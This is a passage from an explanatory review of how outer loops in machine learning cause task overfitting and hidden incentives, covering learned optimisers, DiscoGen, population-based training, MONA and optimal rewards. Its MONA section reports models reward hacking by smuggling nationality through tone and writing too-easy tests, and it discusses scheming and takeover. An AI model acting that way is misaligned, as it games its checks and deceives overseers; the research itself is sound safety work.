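Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, saw task overfitting develop during meta-training. They meta-trained an optimiser with only 197 parameters on a single task, training a small classifier on pictures of clothing. As meta-training went on, they also used the optimiser to train a different network on small photographs. At first it improved on both tasks and beat the best hand-designed optimisers on each. Later it got worse on photographs while still improving on clothing. Two runs with different random seeds followed this pattern, although both were erratic.

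They found that ordinary tuning can have the same effect. They searched for good settings of eight hyperparameters of NAdamW, a hand-designed optimiser, on the clothing task and tried the best ones on four other tasks. There were signs that settings from larger searches did worse on two of these tasks, while more search continued to help on the other two. So tuning eight hyperparameters can be enough to overfit a task, at least when the outer loop uses only one task.

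Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO, a learned optimiser, on far more tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation. They generated the tasks by randomly combining types of network, datasets, losses and sizes. VeLO sets its own step sizes, so the user only has to specify the planned number of training steps. On 83 test tasks similar to those in meta-training, it always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times faster.

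VeLO did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Metz and colleagues report that it fell behind tuned optimisers on models above roughly 500 million parameters, while later work puts the limit at 600 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO did worse than an untuned standard optimiser, even though it used batches four times as large. Only a few of the meta-training tasks had reached even 5% of the size at which VeLO began to fall behind. It also did worse on long runs, although meta-training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a crystal chemistry task, VeLO was far ahead of a rival optimiser up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more it fell behind the rival and did worse than in its own shorter runs.

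Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger workloads against five standard optimisers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four. Its results also depended on the planned number of steps. With the full number, it reached the training target in time on a molecule task but missed it on an advert-click prediction task. With 75% of that number, the results were reversed. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's original results looked better partly because the 83 test tasks resembled its meta-training tasks. The comparison also depends on how strong the other optimisers are. VeLO won on the molecule task in this test, but that was the only one of six similar workloads where its developers had found it behind a tuned version of Adam.

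In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) went back to four small tasks. They meta-trained an optimiser on small classifiers of 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps, which took 4.5 hours on one graphics card. The optimiser then outperformed AdamW and VeLO in training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training. In runs of 50,000 steps on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games it was about level with AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

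Much of the difference comes from the outer loop having less to learn, because Celo2's network sets only the direction of each update. The optimiser then divides the update by its overall size, and the user picks a learning rate for each new task and lowers it on a standard schedule. Suitable step sizes vary widely, and VeLO's differed by up to six orders of magnitude across tasks and parts of a network. A rule for step sizes learned on small tasks can therefore easily get them wrong on a large one. Moudgil and colleagues say that their earlier optimiser, Celo, failed on large models because it had learned its own schedule.

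They also used task augmentation, which randomly rescales the parameters of the networks in meta-training so that four tasks produce a wider range of gradients. The table shows how changes to a simpler version of Celo2 affected the validation loss (lower is better) of a language model with 30 million parameters.

| Design | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default, with 8 units per layer | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
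| 4 units per layer | 4.128 |
| 32 units per layer | 3.869 |
| No normalisation of the update | 3.961 |
| Network also outputs a size for each update | 3.900 |

Augmentation mattered most, which supports the idea that the outer loop needs variety. A very small network did much worse than the default, and larger ones did slightly worse. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the separate learning rate, so the evidence for that choice is less direct.

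VeLO's meta-training took nearly three million TPU-hours, several hundred thousand times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, although the chips differ. In this case, structure improved transfer more than compute did. But the comparison favours Celo2 in one respect, because the researchers tried seven learning rates for it on each new task and ran VeLO once without tuning. The count of four tasks is also too low, because they chose Celo2's design by its results on a language model. This made language modelling part of a human outer loop, so the larger language models are a less independent test than they seem.

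The learned part of Celo2 may also contribute little. Full Celo2 uses a step from Muon that evens out the strength of an update across directions. One version differed from Muon only in applying that step to a learned update instead of momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, it finished at a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. Much of Celo2's success at scale could therefore come from its hand-designed parts, although the simpler version without Muon's step also trained this model stably.

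### Hidden datasets

People and language models can overfit to tasks when they write algorithms by hand. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen to measure this. DiscoGen gives a language-model agent part of a training program to write, such as a loss function or an optimiser. The agent can run experiments on meta-training datasets. After it submits its code, DiscoGen uses that code to train new models on meta-test datasets that the agent has never seen. In one image task, the meta-training datasets include digits and flowers, and the meta-test datasets include cars. To make leaks and tampering less likely, DiscoGen creates the meta-test part only after the agent has finished, and it replaces every file except the ones the agent had to write.

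Goldie and colleagues report that the agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets. They measure this with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons. The table covers tasks where every agent eventually produced three working solutions, so crashes don't affect the ratings. The baseline is a standard human-written algorithm.

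| Algorithm | Rating on known datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 |

The baseline's lead over the best agent grew from 31 rating points to 155 on the hidden set, which raised its expected share of wins from about 54% of comparisons to 71%. Ratings are relative, so they don't measure how much accuracy any algorithm lost. The researchers also reserved slow datasets for the hidden set, so the split wasn't random. But the baseline was tested on the same datasets, so harder tasks alone don't explain its bigger lead.

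Some agents overfitted quite literally to the training tasks by hard-coding the dimensions of the known datasets, so their code crashed on data of a different shape. These agents were relatively small open-weight models or models from 2025, and stronger agents may make fewer such mistakes.

### More tasks and new kinds of task

DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks by combining datasets, editable parts and other options. For the purposes of the bound, this number is misleading because most of the tasks are far from independent. About 98% of them come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of the 14 research fields DiscoGen covers, and recombine the same 17 environments and six parts of one program.

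Goldie and colleagues nevertheless found that more tasks helped. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise an agent's instructions 30 times to improve its results on hidden datasets. They did this four times, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks across the 30 revisions. They then tested the four final sets of instructions on DiscoBench, a fixed set of tasks from DiscoGen. The last column covers four fields that they left out of the tuning.

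| Tasks used in tuning | Rating, known datasets | Rating, hidden datasets | Rating, hidden datasets in new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Ratings on hidden datasets rose with the number of tasks. In familiar fields, the gain from 10 to 30 tasks is larger than the statistical uncertainty, but in new fields the gain is small and the intervals overlap. Each row comes from a single tuning run, so chance could explain part of the trend.

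The instructions from one task were mostly about two small video games, Breakout and Freeway. They listed target scores for each game and told the agent to try particular network sizes, which wouldn't help with predicting greenhouse gas levels, for example. They also named one of the hidden games and gave a score for it, although the model writing them had been told not to reveal the hidden datasets. The instructions from 30 tasks gave more general advice about machine learning.

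For GREMLIN, Gaspard kept DiscoRL's procedure but sought variety by replacing the human-designed games with 16 made from random neural networks. In each game, one network computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, and the other half is a third network's score for the new state. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple policies, such as always taking the same action.

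Gaspard then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 26 games: the 16 random games used in training, four new random games and six designed by people. These agents did better on all 26 than agents trained with the rule before meta-training, but the hand-designed DQN beat them on 25. On a scale where random play scores 0% and DQN 100%, they averaged about 95% on the training games and 96% on the four new random games, so there was no sign of overfitting to the training tasks within random games.

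The rule did much worse on human-designed games. The next table, calculated from Gaspard's average scores, shows how much of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN each learned rule closed. The last four games were all in Disco103's discovery set.

| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 65% | 96% |
| LunarLander | 62% | 75% |
| Breakout | 27% | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 19% | 47% |
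| Qbert | 49% | 287% |
| Seaquest | 37% | 117% |

GREMLIN beat Disco103 on nine of the 16 random training games, but on the human-designed games it averaged 43% and beat Disco103 only on Breakout. Testing on held-out games from the generator would have greatly overstated transfer, because those games come from the same distribution as the training games, as the bound assumes, and the human-designed games don't. The random games all lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, whereas in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum for a long time before it succeeds.

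The shortfall could come from too little variety in the random games, too little training or both. GREMLIN's discovery used 225 million steps of agent experience, while even DiscoRL's smaller rule, Disco57, used about 34 billion. Gaspard ran discovery only once and did not test other types of game, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Transfer and readability

The form of a learned rule also affects how well it transfers. In a 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained several reinforcement learning rules and optimisers on a simulated walking robot or a set of four small video games, then tested them on other environments. They compared networks learned directly, second networks trained to reproduce the outputs of the first, formulas fitted to the first networks, and code written by a language model.

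| Method | Transfer to new environments | Extra agent training needed | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | Varied, but the only method to cope well with many inputs | High | Poor |
| Copy in a network of the same size | Often slightly better than the original | None | Poor |
| Fitted formula | Failed with many inputs | None | Medium |
| Code from a language model | Often the best with few inputs | Low | Good |

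For LPO, the learned variant of PPO, the language model's code did worse than the learned network on the meta-training environments but best of all on new ones. The language model had started from PPO, and its code stayed very close to it. In another test, the best code was almost the same as Adam and beat a learned optimiser on new environments. The language model failed badly with an optimiser that had about 20 inputs, because it could not use most of them. Goldie and colleagues used o3-mini, a model from early 2025, so this limit may not hold for current models.

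Such code may transfer well because it stays near algorithms that people have already tested on hundreds of tasks. Those tasks are in effect a large meta-training set that the experiment didn't count. The researchers also tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate separately for each new environment, using the hand-designed algorithm that the language model started from. As with Celo2, part of the transfer therefore came from leaving a setting to be tuned for the new task. The researchers meta-trained each rule only once, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

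Readable code also lets a reviewer find a hard-coded image size or a score target for Breakout without running any experiments. The formulas were harder to follow than the code because they contained many unexplained constants.

### Detecting task overfitting

When nobody can read the learned rule, the best evidence of overfitting is a record of its scores over the course of meta-training. If performance keeps improving on the meta-training tasks but gets worse on others, as it did with the clothing classifier, the outer loop is overfitting to its tasks. One lower score on a new task proves little, since that task may be harder. Testers therefore need to run a well-tuned baseline on both the meta-training tasks and the new ones, and check whether the learned rule's advantage shrinks on the new ones.

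A short horizon can produce similar failures. VeLO had trouble with long runs on a task where its shorter runs had gone well, which suggests that the cause was the length of the run rather than the task. Testers can separate the two causes by lengthening the run on a familiar task and, separately, changing the task while keeping a familiar length. They should also include tasks that differ from the meta-training tasks to varying degrees, because GREMLIN would have passed a test that used only new random games.

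Task variety has the broadest support of the possible remedies. It helped LPG, Celo2 and the DiscoGen instructions, three very different systems. VeLO's results suggest that the training tasks have to vary in the feature that will change, since training on thousands of small models did not prepare it for large ones. Restricting the update rule also has measured support, mainly from Celo2's ablations on one language model, but people usually still have to tune a learning rate for every new task.

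Hidden meta-test sets can change which rule developers choose, though they don't improve a rule by themselves. In the DiscoGen experiment, the instructions tuned on five tasks had the highest rating on the known datasets but came third of four on the hidden ones.

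## Incentives that appear when an outer loop is added

An outer loop can change a learner's behaviour for the worse even if its scores are exact and the task stays the same. This can happen when the learner's outputs affect the data it sees later. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by learning what readers like, or by changing the readership so that clicks become easier to predict, for example by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. The owners want only the first, but the accuracy score rewards both. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in small simulations that adding an outer loop can make a learner use the unwanted method, even with the same performance measure.

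### Learners that change their own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who visits the site (covariate shift) or what a given visitor likes (concept shift). A crash-prediction model trained on summer data also faces a shift when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the model didn't cause the snow.

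Such shifts can be useful, as when drivers avoid the crashes that a collision alarm predicts. They can also be side effects that don't benefit the learner. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a system that summarises passages and then summarises the summaries, so each round of training changes the inputs to the higher levels. Its developers did not measure how severe this shift was, but further training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

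Performative prediction, a neighbouring field, studies models whose deployment changes future data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends it to cases where outside causes, such as the seasons, also shift the data. Researchers in this field usually ask how to predict well despite the shift, whereas Krueger and colleagues ask when a learner will cause a shift in order to score better.

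An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

In the news example, the incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. Training that considers only the current click hides this incentive from the recommender. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many clicks can reveal it, but the recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't identify which articles drive readers away. A fixed dataset creates no such incentive, because no output can change the data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this point about language models trained on existing text,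 and adds that it no longer holds once they train on AI-written text.

Hiding an incentive still allows the behaviour it rewards to happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a recommender for keeping its readers' preferences fixed, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### Population-based training

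Their main outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It trains many learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Train every learner for $T$ inner steps, where $T$ is called the interval.
2. Score every learner.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both parameters and hyperparameters.
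4. Randomly perturb the hyperparameters of all the learners, but not their parameters.

Because the hyperparameters change during training, PBT finds a schedule instead of one fixed setting. It can also select on scores that have no gradient, such as a measure of translation quality. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) used it to train WaveNet, a model that generates human speech.

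Population-based training (PBT) has more control over a learner than most outer loops. Bayesian optimisation can influence the trained parameters only through the hyperparameters it chooses. PBT also copies parameters directly from one learner to another, many times within a single training run, so it can spread a behaviour that one learner has picked up by chance.

### A game against one's past self

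The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both actions:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step, whatever the agent did before. But cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the gain at the next step counts as $\gamma$, so cooperating is better overall only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0. An agent trained in this way is myopic, or short-sighted, and should learn to defect, which is how it passes the test.

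Defection is the intended behaviour here because cooperation stands for sacrificing current performance to change later conditions. In the news example, cooperating would mean recommending an article that few readers will click, in order to drive away the readers who are hard to predict.

The agent's policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which sets its probability of defecting, $P = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If the previous action was $s$, the expected update is

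$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha\,P(1-P)\,\big[r(s, \text{defect}) - r(s, \text{cooperate})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,P(1-P)$$

Defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating in both rows of the table, so the inner loop pushes the agent towards defection at every step. Earlier cooperation raises the reward for both actions by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

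This calculation answers a question that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left open in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). His sources had told him that agents trained with policy gradients defect in such games, but he wondered whether an agent in a good situation might get more reward than it expected and so reinforce the policy that led there. With plain REINFORCE, this does not happen on average because the extra reward is the same for both actions.

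In the experiments, agents trained without an outer loop almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) to tune the learning rate, judging each agent only by its reward on the last step of each interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the inner loop's discount was still 0 and the reward table was the same.

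Larger populations tend to include agents with more extreme starting values. The starting values of $\theta$ came from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts at about 82% cooperation, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 96%. By the formula above, the inner loop changes $\theta$ about a seventh as fast for the agent at 96% as for one at 50%. Short intervals let PBT copy such highly cooperative agents more often, before the inner loop has turned them into defectors.

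A shorter interval makes behaviour less short-sighted. PBT scored only the last step of each interval, so a longer interval didn't add more rewards to the score and only made copying less frequent.

### Two ways an outer loop can favour cooperation

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale, because the reward at the end of an interval partly depends on actions taken earlier in it. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents learned to cooperate when $T$ was greater than 1, but not when $T$ was 1 and the total included only the immediate reward. The effect therefore isn't specific to PBT.

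The time scale can't be the whole explanation, because PBT led to cooperation even with $T = 1$. The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current policy and situation. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to be in the lower row of the table, where both rewards are higher. PBT compares agents without allowing for this, so it credits the policy with rewards that come from the situation.

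An example in the paper's appendix has five agents and no inner loop. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting, and PBT copies the best agent over the worst after every step. The table applies the reward rules to this example. It assumes that the earliest agent is chosen when there is a tie, and that an agent keeps its last action when PBT replaces its policy.

| Step | Actions of agents 1–5 | Rewards | Effect of copying |
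|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C C C C | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | D D C C C | −1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | None (one defector replaces another) |
| 3 | D D C C C | −1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | C D C C C | −1, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | None (one cooperator replaces another) |
| 5 | C D C C C | 0, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | C C C C C | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | None |

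The first defection raises the agent's reward, and one other agent copies it. Each defector then plays against its own earlier defection, and copies of cooperators replace both. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats, with the two defectors copying each other. By their reward table, however, both would be earning −1/2 at the third step, so defection should die out. This makes the case for their mechanism slightly stronger.

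A control experiment for this mechanism had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount of 0, which here means that the agent records the average reward it has received for each action. The agent chooses the action with the higher average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so the averages give extra weight to the reward of −1/2 for defecting after defecting and the reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating. The two averages can then become almost equal, and the agent keeps cooperating most of the time.

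The agents cooperated on about 80–90% of steps in 3 of the 5 runs in the paper's main figure. Across all 30 runs, including those five, this failure occurred in 10, so the main figure makes it look more common than it was. It also depended on a special start, in which the researchers set the previous action to "cooperate" and gave the agent one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original experiment.

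The recorded averages fit this account. An agent that cooperates on a fraction $p$ of steps earns $-(1-p)/2$ per step in the long run. In the failed runs both averages were about −0.07, which implies that $p$ was about 86%.

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 can still learn behaviour that isn't short-sighted, even without an outer loop. The researchers chose the starting conditions to produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it would occur in practice.

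### A supervised version

The other test involves only prediction. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, without any input. Both average 0, so the best predictions are $\hat{y}_1 = \hat{y}_2 = 0$. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of $\sigma^2$, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

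With squared-error loss, predicting just over 0.5 for $y_2$ adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected loss and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's expected loss. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, a learner that keeps making this bad prediction has a lower average loss than one that predicts correctly.

Gradient descent on the current loss pulls $\hat{y}_2$ towards 0, and learners without an outer loop passed this test as well. Learners trained using PBT with a large population often predicted more than 0.5. This matters for supervised learning, whose theory usually assumes that predictions can't affect later data. When they do, a learner trained on one loss at a time may not learn to use that influence, but an outer loop that compares learners over time rewards those that happen to use it.

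### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop evaluates that learner, so any later benefit from its actions goes to other learners.

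In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping makes an agent's situation depend on another agent's previous action instead of its own. If a share $q$ of the agents cooperate, a cooperator then earns $q - 1$ on average and a defector earns $q - 1/2$. The defector earns 1/2 more for any value of $q$, so PBT copies defectors. Without swapping, a steady cooperator earns 1/2 more than a steady defector.

Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level without PBT in both tests, and it prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 agents and an interval of 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

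The method also needs many copies of the environment that are similar and don't affect one another. A news site could try to rotate recommenders among separate groups of readers, but the groups would have to stay similar, and readers in different groups could not share articles with each other.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues built a simple recommender simulation to test whether the effect extends beyond one-parameter agents. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, it draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender places one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article according to their type's interests. That user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows.

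The recommender is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It trains on which article each user clicks and chooses the top article at random, with probabilities proportional to its predictions. Each of the 20 trials had 20 recommenders that started with identical users. In the version with population-based training (PBT), the outer loop replaced the less accurate recommenders with copies of the more accurate ones every 10 steps. It tuned no hyperparameters, so copying was its only effect.

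With PBT, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly all of the readership.

Faster learning could by itself explain faster change, since a better recommender shows people more of what they like, so the researchers compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

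Matching on accuracy is helpful but not decisive, because the shift itself makes users easier to predict and so raises accuracy. A version of PBT that copied randomly chosen recommenders would be a useful extra control, because it would separate the effect of selecting for accuracy from the effect of copying alone.

In this simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift with PBT and mainly slowed learning without PBT. The readerships diverge during a run, so a recommender adapted to one is poorly suited to the next. The method is therefore least suitable where learners change their environments a lot, which is where developers would most want it.

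### How far the results reach

The researchers designed all the environments as toy examples in which a shift could increase reward. In the recommender simulation, readers change even without an outer loop, and the experiment shows only that PBT increases the change. The results also held only if the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the readership changed faster than individual readers' interests. These experiments don't show that PBT has caused such a shift in a real product.

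PBT is also an unusually direct outer loop because it copies parameters. It tuned a learning rate as well in the two small tests, but not in the recommender. The REINFORCE control adjusted the policy's parameters directly too. The experiments therefore don't show how strong the effect would be for an outer loop that can change only hyperparameters or a loss function.

A hyperparameter search could in principle have the same effect as PBT. If it could adjust the discount factor and scored agents by their total reward in the prisoner's dilemma, it would favour discount factors above 1/2. Tuning the learning rate could also help a cooperative agent survive, because a low rate slows its drift towards defection. But each outer update in a hyperparameter search has much less control over a large network than a PBT update has over an agent with one parameter.

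Carlsmith argues that outer loops may select much more weakly than gradient descent. Choosing one of 1,000 learners provides at most about 10 bits of information, and the choice is limited to behaviours that some learner already has, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter at every step. This is a good reason to doubt that population-based training (PBT) would produce a complicated long-term plan in a large model, but a simple habit that already varies between learners needs much less selection.

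Researchers have discussed this work more than they have replicated it. It began as a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats auto-induced shift as one of two main problems that changing data pose for alignment. Later writers have mostly asked what it means for a learner to be short-sighted.

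### Keeping learners short-sighted

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode", the period that training is supposed to optimise. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period whose consequences training actually pushes the model to optimise, and an outer loop can make it longer. In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. Even if ordinary training treats every game separately, this selection favours an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one.

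Developers therefore can't infer the incentivised episode from a setting such as $\gamma = 0$. Carlsmith recommends examining the whole training process and testing it experimentally. The prisoner's dilemma test is one such experiment, since developers can run it on the combination of inner and outer loops they plan to use.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method that uses short-sightedness as a safeguard. They wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later one that earns undeserved reward. Their method ignores later rewards when it trains an action and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

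$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \; r(s,a) + r^{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The experiment was designed so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's score was about the best achievable without information about nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its performance.

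MONA also blocked the hack in a coding task and in a small grid world. But it can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

The hack returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the outcome served as the approval score. The model being trained then learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Approval works as a safeguard only if it reflects what the overseer expects an action to do, because a score based on the actual outcome restores the incentive that short-sighted training had removed.

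An outer loop could bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA is designed to prevent. In MONA's coding task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA by writing tests that were too easy, but its programs did worse on held-out tests. An outer loop that chose between the two methods by training reward would therefore have picked ordinary training, while one that used the held-out tests would have picked MONA. An outer loop could also tune the number of future steps that training takes into account, which MONA's developers can set to more than one. If it did so by training reward, it could favour a longer horizon, because in the grid-world task a longer horizon made the hack more likely and the hack earned extra reward.

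Short-sighted training also doesn't ensure short-sighted reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if the agent believes its predecessor reasons the same way, it may conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor also refrained, which leaves it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. It would then act like a far-sighted agent while still caring only about the current episode. A commenter on the post argues that policy gradients train against such reasoning, provided that training includes similar situations, but that selection between whole policies, as in PBT, could encourage it.

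Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) is similarly cautious about MONA. It argues that MONA favours models that care about the return on a single action over those that care about reward for a whole episode. This could make a takeover harder, because one action can achieve little. But MONA could also produce a model with a mixture of other motives, and models that each care about a single action might still find ways to work together.

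## How a tuned objective can drift from what its designers want

An outer loop can settle on a training objective that its designers would reject if they understood it, even when its scores are exact and its search succeeds. The argument for this has three steps:

1. An outer loop keeps an inner objective because models trained on it scored well on the outer objective. It doesn't check whether the two objectives favour the same behaviour in general.
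2. An inner objective can therefore differ from the outer one and still win. If the difference makes up for a weak learner or a short training run, it can even be the reason for winning.
3. The outer loop tests only certain learners, run lengths and tasks. A model that trains for longer, has more capacity or works elsewhere may follow the inner objective to a point where the two disagree.

The one-parameter loss with $\varphi = 4$ fits this pattern. It scored best because one step of training on it gave exactly the right answer, $\theta = 2$, but further training moves $\theta$ towards 4. A more powerful optimiser gets there sooner. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.5, $\theta$ reaches 4 in a single step. A better starting point doesn't help either, because a model that starts at the right answer, 2, moves to 3 on its first step.

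Outer loops select objectives by their results, so the first step in the argument is true by definition. Systems vary in how often the winning objective differs from the outer objective, and in how often a stronger model follows the winning objective where the two differ.

### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a formal definition of the best reward for training a particular agent. The task of finding it became known as the optimal reward problem. For an agent $A$, a set of possible rewards $\mathcal{R}$ and a range of environments $E$, the optimal reward is

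$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_E\big[F\big(h(A, r, E)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ is the agent's whole history of learning in $E$ with the reward $r$, and $F$ scores that history. $F$ is the outer objective and $r$ the inner one. The model for this was evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger, pain and curiosity.

In one test, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score rose by 1 for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many beat the best reward function based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range of values helped. Some reward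 functions made freedom from thirst so attractive that the agent drank far more and ate too little.

The best reward here differed from the score, but the difference looks harmless. The reward gave at least 0.5 for not being hungry, more than ten times the thirst penalty, so a stronger learner would probably still spend its time eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a reward different from the designer's own helps because it makes up for the agent's limits. They called the choice of reward a "meta-optimization" problem. In their first experiment, an agent looked for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. With this reward alone, the agent moved at random when the worm was beyond its planning range. A bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently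 made it search systematically, which sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. With eight or more steps of planning, the agent could find a path to any worm, and no reward did better than the designer's.

Another of their agents could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see the worm until it reached the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
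| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The tuned reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating a worm and 0.989 to the bonus. The bonus is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Taking an action last used ten steps ago instead of one last used two steps ago therefore earned about 0.40 more, which is over twice the reward for a worm. An agent that could see the worm would still earn the bonus, even though it would not need it.

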